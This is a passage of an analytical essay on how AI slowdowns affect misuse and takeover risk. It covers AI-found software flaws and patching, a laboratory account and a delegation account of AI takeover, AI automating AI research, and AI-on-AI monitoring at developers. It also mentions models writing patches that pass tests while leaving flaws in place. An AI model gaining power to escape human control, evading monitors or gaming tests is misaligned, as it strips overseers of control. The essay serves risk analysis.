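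Defenders have some advantages. One repair to a shared program protects everyone who installs it, and a developer can let defenders use a new model before the public gets it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has become very good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse.

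Repairs have come much more slowly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, VulnCheck, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and counted only 217 marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the code. In the two months before Garrity's review, the ledger gained more than 4,600 entries and just 15 fixes.

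The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 repairs out of 5,087 reported flaws, because it includes those that maintainers released without replying to the report. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that the ledger also omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Even so, the backlog is growing. A copy of the dashboard from May, preserved by Openwall (2026), lists 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports. Since then, the share repaired has doubled from 6% to 12%, but unrepaired reports have tripled to about 4,460.

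Some of those reports describe nothing dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not security flaws. A false report still takes a volunteer an evening to check. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI scanner, checks every finding before sending it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of his 120 reports. That is a small sample from his own product, but Anthropic also identifies human review as the bottleneck.

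AI could in principle also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often closed one route and missed others, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard cases can't establish how well AI does on ordinary repairs, and newer models have come out since. But if capability stalled while AI was still better at finding flaws than at fixing them, defenders would be stuck with that imbalance.

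Large companies with paid staff have kept up better. Microsoft's monthly update covered 1,415 flaws in October, up from about 100 a month before June, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). But a repair protects only the customers who install it. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch other flaws, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Those figures use data from February, before the surge in AI-found flaws.

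### Whether more known flaws have meant more attacks

So far, attackers have exploited only a tiny share of the flaws AI has found. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share attackers exploit fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. AI-found flaws don't seem unusually useful to attackers, who had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck could trace to AI, or 1.3%.

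This is good evidence that doubling the number of known flaws does not double the danger. Attackers already had more flaws than they could use, and they concentrate on the few that give them a lot of access, as *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also found. But the number of exploited flaws still rose, even as their share of the total fell. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a larger rise from Google's data than VulnCheck found.

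| Count | Growth in published flaws | Growth in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous half-year | 45% | 10% |
| Cisco Talos, cited by Hinton, against a year earlier | 105% | 37% |
| Google, cited by Woollacott, January to August 2026 | monthly number more than doubled | 71% above the 2025 monthly average |

The three organisations keep different lists, so the range is unsurprising. None of them counts victims, even though one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations.

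Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a far shorter time from the security company Rapid7. The two figures must cover different sets of flaws, and VulnCheck's set includes many that were years old before anyone used them. By either measure, attackers usually start before the typical organisation has installed the fix.

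VulnCheck warns that exploitation often follows publication by months or years, so the 1.4% may rise. That figure also covers only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a new flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. The closest available measure of such secret use is Google's count of flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, which rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. That increase is modest given how much AI's ability to find flaws grew over the same period.

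### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare. The buffer begins when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and ends when that ability becomes widely available. The host of the *Helen Toner* episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast explains that the first demonstration is usually expensive. Costs then fall, and other developers catch up.

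Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that using the buffer well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands permanently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar case from the history of nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for training a frontier model, but much less of one for using a finished open-weight model, which is a file anyone can copy.

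A buffer is useful only if someone can build a defence before it ends. If no defence is known yet, restricting access gives people time to invent one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI's capabilities. That seems right, since delaying the release of a dangerous model also lengthens the buffer.

For hacking, defenders now have little time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months, according to Poireault's account of the Moody's report. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag in general ability at about three months, which is probably too low because some open-weight developers tune their models to tests. Neither estimate accounts for models that developers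 keep to themselves. If a company uses a dangerous model internally for three months before anyone outside learns of it, other defenders lose those months.

The patching figures allow a rough estimate of how many more flaws remain open when the lag is shorter. Suppose organisations close half of their remaining flaws every 87 days, in line with Moody's median. After six months 23% of the flaws are still open, and after ten months 9%. With a buffer of four to seven months, 38% to 18% are still open when the ability becomes common. These estimates are optimistic because the 87 days start when a flaw becomes public, and defenders first have to find it and write a fix.

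### When capability stalls

Existing dangerous abilities would keep spreading during a capability plateau, even though new ones would stop appearing. Open-weight developers would catch up with the frontier, probably within a year judging by the current lag. The price of using a given level of ability would also keep falling, as long as developers kept finding more efficient ways to run models. Misuse could therefore be more common after a plateau begins than before it.

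The main benefit of a plateau would be giving defenders time to repair existing software. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in that software, and properly repaired flaws stay repaired. Hinton reports that Cisco Talos already expects the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. While capability keeps rising, each new model can search the same code again and find flaws that its predecessor missed. During a plateau, defenders could eventually repair all the flaws that AI can find, except those in newly written code.

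They would need a long plateau, though. Between late May and early November 2026, maintainers repaired about 100 of the flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard each month. At that rate they would take nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The work would take less time if many of the reports are false or trivial, but more time if it included valid flaws among the more than 30,000 findings that outside firms had not yet reviewed, which this estimate leaves out.

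A plateau's effect on misuse also depends on what AI can already do when progress stops. A plateau shortly before AI could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be extremely valuable. If progress stopped shortly after that point, the ability would still become cheap and common, without better AI to help with vaccines or detection.

### When defenders are slow

Slow adoption wastes the buffer if defenders are the ones adopting slowly, and they often have reason to. A hospital has to test a software update before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive, and it has the same concerns about liability and checking that delay its use of AI in general. Criminals can ignore most of these constraints. The threat could therefore rise while adoption stays low, contrary to the assumption in the merged argument.

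Attackers also face obstacles to using AI. Moody's analysts thought that high computing costs and restricted access to frontier models were limiting its use in large attacks, but that these barriers were probably temporary. They knew of no publicly documented criminal campaign on the scale of the break-ins that developers' own AI agents had carried out during testing. If attackers adopted AI more slowly than defenders, defenders would gain time.

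Slow adoption also gives attackers fewer AI systems to attack. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 28 exploited flaws in AI products, many of which companies had connected to sensitive data. A firm can't lose data through a product it hasn't installed. This advantage comes from being cautious about AI in general office work, and a firm can do that while still using AI to check its own software.

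### When the money runs out

An investment bust could widen access to dangerous AI or narrow it.

Bankrupt data-centre companies would sell or rent out their chips cheaply, lowering one of the barriers Moody's identified. The effect on price would be modest, since halving the cost of running a model would equal about three months of the usual thirteenfold yearly fall. Ownership may matter more than price, because a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider watching for suspicious requests.

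In an investment bust, laid-off staff would take their knowledge with them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research, for fear that hostile governments would hire them. The comparison is loose, since AI engineers have many more legal employers to choose from. A failing developer might also cut the teams that detect misuse or protect its models from theft, and the theft of a frontier model would immediately end any delay before malicious actors could use it.

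In an investment bust, open-weight models would be obvious candidates for cuts at struggling companies because they cost a lot to train and earn little directly. If their lag behind the best closed models grew from about six months to eighteen, defenders would have three times as long to prepare for each new ability. But Chinese developers have state funding and might keep releasing open-weight models. Models that people have already downloaded would also remain available, so a bust would limit access only to abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

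If investors stopped subsidising AI services and prices rose, a profitable criminal gang could pay more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free program. Anthropic's scanning service is free for open-source projects, but a company short of cash might well stop offering it. The end of subsidies could therefore reduce AI use by both attackers and defenders and still leave defenders worse off.

A bust would probably widen access more than it narrowed it over the first year or two, because the chips, staff and downloaded models already exist. The benefit of a longer lag would come later, and only if funding for open-weight models stayed low.

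### What else an attacker needs

Many sceptics think all of this exaggerates AI's role. They believe that attackers mainly lack materials, practical skill and the organisation to carry out a plan without getting caught, and that a chatbot supplies none of these.

The history of terrorism gives them some support. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it had hoped. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by RAND in 2024, found that teams planning a mock attack produced plans that were no more viable with a language model than with the internet alone.

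The RAND experiment used models from 2023 and tested planning, not laboratory work. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. This precaution doesn't prove that a novice would succeed. Materials and hands-on skill probably remain serious obstacles in biology, and they give governments something to control, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers.

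The sceptics' case is weaker for hacking, which needs no rare materials. The skill is largely programming, where AI has improved fastest, and AI agents can now do some of the organising too. The 1.4% figure supports the sceptics up to a point, since it suggests that something other than a shortage of known flaws was limiting attackers in early 2026. If the limit was a shortage of skilled people, a plateau at today's level would not preserve that shortage, because agents that could do their work already exist and are getting cheaper.

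## What each slowdown does to takeover

Unlike misuse, a takeover by AI systems does not require a person who wants to do harm. People who worry about takeover describe two main ways it could happen.

In the laboratory account, AI systems do more and more of a developer's research. Each generation helps build a better one until the systems far exceed human ability and people can no longer stop any whose aims turn out to be wrong. This takes chips, data and a developer willing to continue, but hardly any customers.

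In the delegation account, AI systems gain power through the roles society gives them. Companies let them manage budgets and hiring, and governments let them run services and weapons, because the systems work well or because rivals are doing the same. Eventually people can't take these roles back, and this can happen without any AI system planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and would have less reason to serve them if machines supplied both.

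| Slowdown | Laboratory account | Delegation account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau below the level needed | Blocks it while the plateau lasts | Keeps AI out of roles it can't fill |
| Capability plateau above that level | Doesn't block it | Doesn't block it |
| Slow adoption | Leaves it almost alone | Delays it |
| Disappointing revenue | Could speed it up or slow it down | Delays it only if customers are using AI less |
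| Investment bust | Delays it if leading developers lose compute | Delays better products but may push employers towards cheap existing ones |

### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

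A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated them, using a 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI had used for its own list of over sixty research tasks. The 26% in the title is the share of work that Claude led, meaning that it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

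Claude was grading Claude, so the exact level is doubtful, but a constant bias in the grading wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The bigger limitation is that a share of tasks is a poor measure of speed. If those tasks had taken up 26% of the staff's time and now took none, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from work that people and Claude do together.

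METR measured speed more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back.

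The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check why METR credits AI with so much of the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted the reasons.

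If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. She is on METR's staff but did not take part in the study. If better algorithms and more training compute each used to supply half the growth in capability, and compute is still growing at its old rate, then algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes a simple formula:

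research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling output without extra compute for experiments takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster. She therefore settles on a speed-up of very roughly tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold figure from her formula. The agreement shouldn't count for much, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Cotra's figure would change a lot if labour mattered more or less than her formula assumes.

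### What AI still can't do alone

Tests of complete research projects have gone much worse for AI. Epoch AI asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye (2026), who reported the results that October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concluded that AI could not yet automate AI R&D.

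*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter about the test, argues that most other tests measure only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

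One technique and two papers are a small sample, and outsiders can usually test only released models. But the results don't contradict METR's, because an assistant that writes all the code and runs all the experiments can make a researcher far faster even if it can't choose a good research question. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

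Judgement seems to be improving too. Anthropic asked Claude to choose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing a next step is easier than choosing a project, so this is only modest evidence that AI will soon manage whole projects.

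### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's report sharply changed a prominent forecast by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In August 2026, the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research gave less than a 4% chance, even with its most aggressive settings, that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply a speed-up of that size.

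All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The forecasters estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July to September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation grades gives late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's speed-up, the middle estimate was February 2027.

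The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because several depend on data from one company and the METR report was the biggest influence. If the true acceleration were nearer 1.1 than 1.9, much of the change in the forecast would disappear. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible errors. But they were surprised because AI was speeding up research more than they had expected, so the later dates they gave before also deserve less trust.

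Tom Davidson studies whether automated research could lead to runaway progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he says he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. A shortage of compute for experiments could still limit that acceleration. He adds that full automation would make progress two or three times faster even without runaway acceleration, and that society couldn't handle that pace either.

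Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch. Companies define their thresholds differently, so this may reflect Google's definitions as much as its progress.

### Unreleased models

The laboratory account depends on a developer's best models, which may not be for sale. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The internal models make that reading untenable. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies run their AI on perhaps 10,000 times as much compute as an outside user can, so they can do more even with the same model.

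In late November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. If developers hold such models back, the public will see fewer impressive launches and investors will see less new revenue. To outsiders, this would look like a capability plateau, even though the developers' internal models would be more capable than ever.

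### When capability stalls below or above the needed level

While it lasts, a genuine plateau prevents the takeover described in the laboratory account, which requires each generation of AI to produce a better one. Even if AI did 90% of a developer's research, the process would stall if that research stopped producing more capable systems.

A plateau's effect on takeover risk depends heavily on the level at which progress stops. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, though METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A lasting plateau at the July level would probably have prevented the events in the laboratory account.

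The danger of takeover could return quickly after a temporary stall in capabilities. If developers kept buying chips and their stock doubled every year, they would have eight times as many after a three-year stall. Whoever then found a better method could immediately use it on a much larger scale than was possible when progress stopped. The stall would still give safety researchers time to study systems that weren't about to become obsolete, and governments time to prepare rules before the next advance.

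A plateau protects against takeover only if AI systems stop improving before they are able to take control. If they are already able to, safety depends on what they are inclined to do and on whether people's safeguards work. Nobody knows what level of capability takeover requires, and flat test scores would not show whether systems had stopped just below or just above it.

The number of AI systems can also keep growing after their abilities stop improving. If a model needs a tenth of the computing power to run, the same chips can run ten times as many copies. Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate, reported in October 2026, was that the world could soon have nearly two billion AI agents if they run on cheap models. More copies of a system that can't do original research may not together match a brilliant researcher, but they could do much more of what the system can already do.

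### How weak sales could move compute inside

Slow adoption barely affects the laboratory account, although a model with fewer outside customers has fewer people finding its faults. The developer's own monitoring then matters more. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked over a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and around 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These figures show how heavily the company relies on AI to monitor AI, but not how many harmful actions the systems miss.

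Low sales could even speed up internal research. Willison (2026) relays an August 2026 Financial Times story that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so its overall sales were not weak. But if most customers are content with a cheap model, a developer may gain more by giving its own researchers the chips that would have run its best model for customers.

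A fall in demand can leave a developer with more or fewer chips for research, depending on whether investors keep paying for them. Suppose a developer leases 100 chips and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. Demand then falls by half, which frees 30 chips. If investors keep paying for the leases, the developer can use 70 chips for research, 75% more than before. If investors leave, it may have to give up 50 chips. It would need 30 of the remaining 50 to serve its customers, who are now its only source of income, so research would get 20, half as many as before.

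Long leases make the inward shift more likely at first, because the developer owes rent whether or not customers use the chips. The shortage would come later, when the developer couldn't renew its leases or pay for new ones. A bust that left Google and the strongest start-up well funded might never cause that shortage at the companies furthest along the path the laboratory account describes.

Cotra's formula suggests that halving the compute for experiments while labour stayed the same would cut research output by about 29%. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a developer that lost half its research chips might lose half its labour as well as half its compute for experiments, and its output would then fall by half. A laboratory that relied mostly on AI labour would therefore be more exposed to a chip shortage than one staffed by people, unless its AI systems found ways to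 do the same research with less compute.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing a developer shift compute to internal research. Anthropic has started to publish figures on how it divides its compute, but it dropped a planned METR check of the split between capability and safety work midway through the study, according to Bot Mutiny. The amount of compute a developer uses for its own research would be a better warning sign for the laboratory account than its sales figures.

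### Limiting power through deployment

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their hope in controlling deployment. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A highly capable system without access to money, machines or other people's computers has little power. They want organisations to give each AI system only the permissions its job requires, to monitor what it does, and to install automatic shut-offs like those that stop trading when a stock market falls too fast.

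Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies wouldn't give an AI system an important role, such as running a supply chain, until it had done well in smaller jobs. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail in those first. Firms that deploy unsafe products also lose customers and attract lawsuits. On this view, slow adoption makes AI safer because people learn from each small failure before they hand over anything larger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades.

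This is a strong case against a careless version of the delegation account, in which society hands everything to machines it barely knows. It is weaker where commercial pressure favors delegating broadly. An employer that gives an AI system broad permissions needs fewer people to supervise it, and a competitor that takes this risk may stay ahead for years before anything goes wrong. Good conduct in minor jobs is also imperfect evidence of good conduct in major ones, where a system has different opportunities and its mistakes do more harm.

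The argument is weakest against the laboratory account, because the customers, insurers and courts that restrain outside deployment have little say over research inside a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the same permissions and monitors should apply inside the laboratory, and that even an extremely capable system would have to acquire power outside it. Both points are reasonable, but they make safety depend on a few companies' internal controls rather than on the slow spread of AI through the economy.

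### How fast society could use up an overhang

Delegation can also catch up quickly, because the capability overhang grows while adoption lags. If the barriers to adoption then fall, organisations could hand over as much to AI in a few years as they would otherwise have handed over in decades.

Suppose AI could do 60% of the important decision-making in an industry but does only 3%. If that gap closed over thirty years, AI's share would grow by about 2 percentage points a year. If it closed in three years, the share would grow by 19 points a year. People would then have little time to learn from failures, and organisations might dismiss the staff who knew how to do the work before anyone discovered a serious fault. The protection Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from small steps, and a long delay followed by a rush would provide few of them.

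Some barriers to adoption could fall for many organisations at once. A court could settle who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, or an insurer could start covering them. A software supplier can add an agent to a program that thousands of firms already use. Similarly, GPT-5's automatic model switch changed how people used ChatGPT. Changing a chatbot's settings is much easier than reorganising a hospital, but many office jobs are already done entirely in software.

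Other barriers would remain after the first ones fell. A hospital that got insurance would still have disorganised records, and a factory would still need machinery that an AI system can operate. A sudden rush is therefore more likely in finance, customer service and software than in medicine or manufacturing. It would be most dangerous where those sectors control things everyone else depends on, such as payments or cloud computing.

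A bust might start such a rush. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most losses of routine jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s happened around recessions. In a crash caused by AI spending, employers short of money might likewise replace staff with existing AI systems, which could be cheap if data-centre owners badly needed customers. But employers might also postpone the costly reorganisation that makes AI useful, and a failed supplier could leave them without support. A crash would at least delay the better systems that the most important roles require.

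Under the delegation account, a capability plateau would limit AI to roles that existing systems can fill, but organisations could keep handing over those roles for years. They would also have time to learn the systems' faults. Whether this made society safer would depend on how people used that knowledge. A government could keep trained staff for the decisions AI handles badly, or it might decide after ten years without a disaster that it no longer needed them.
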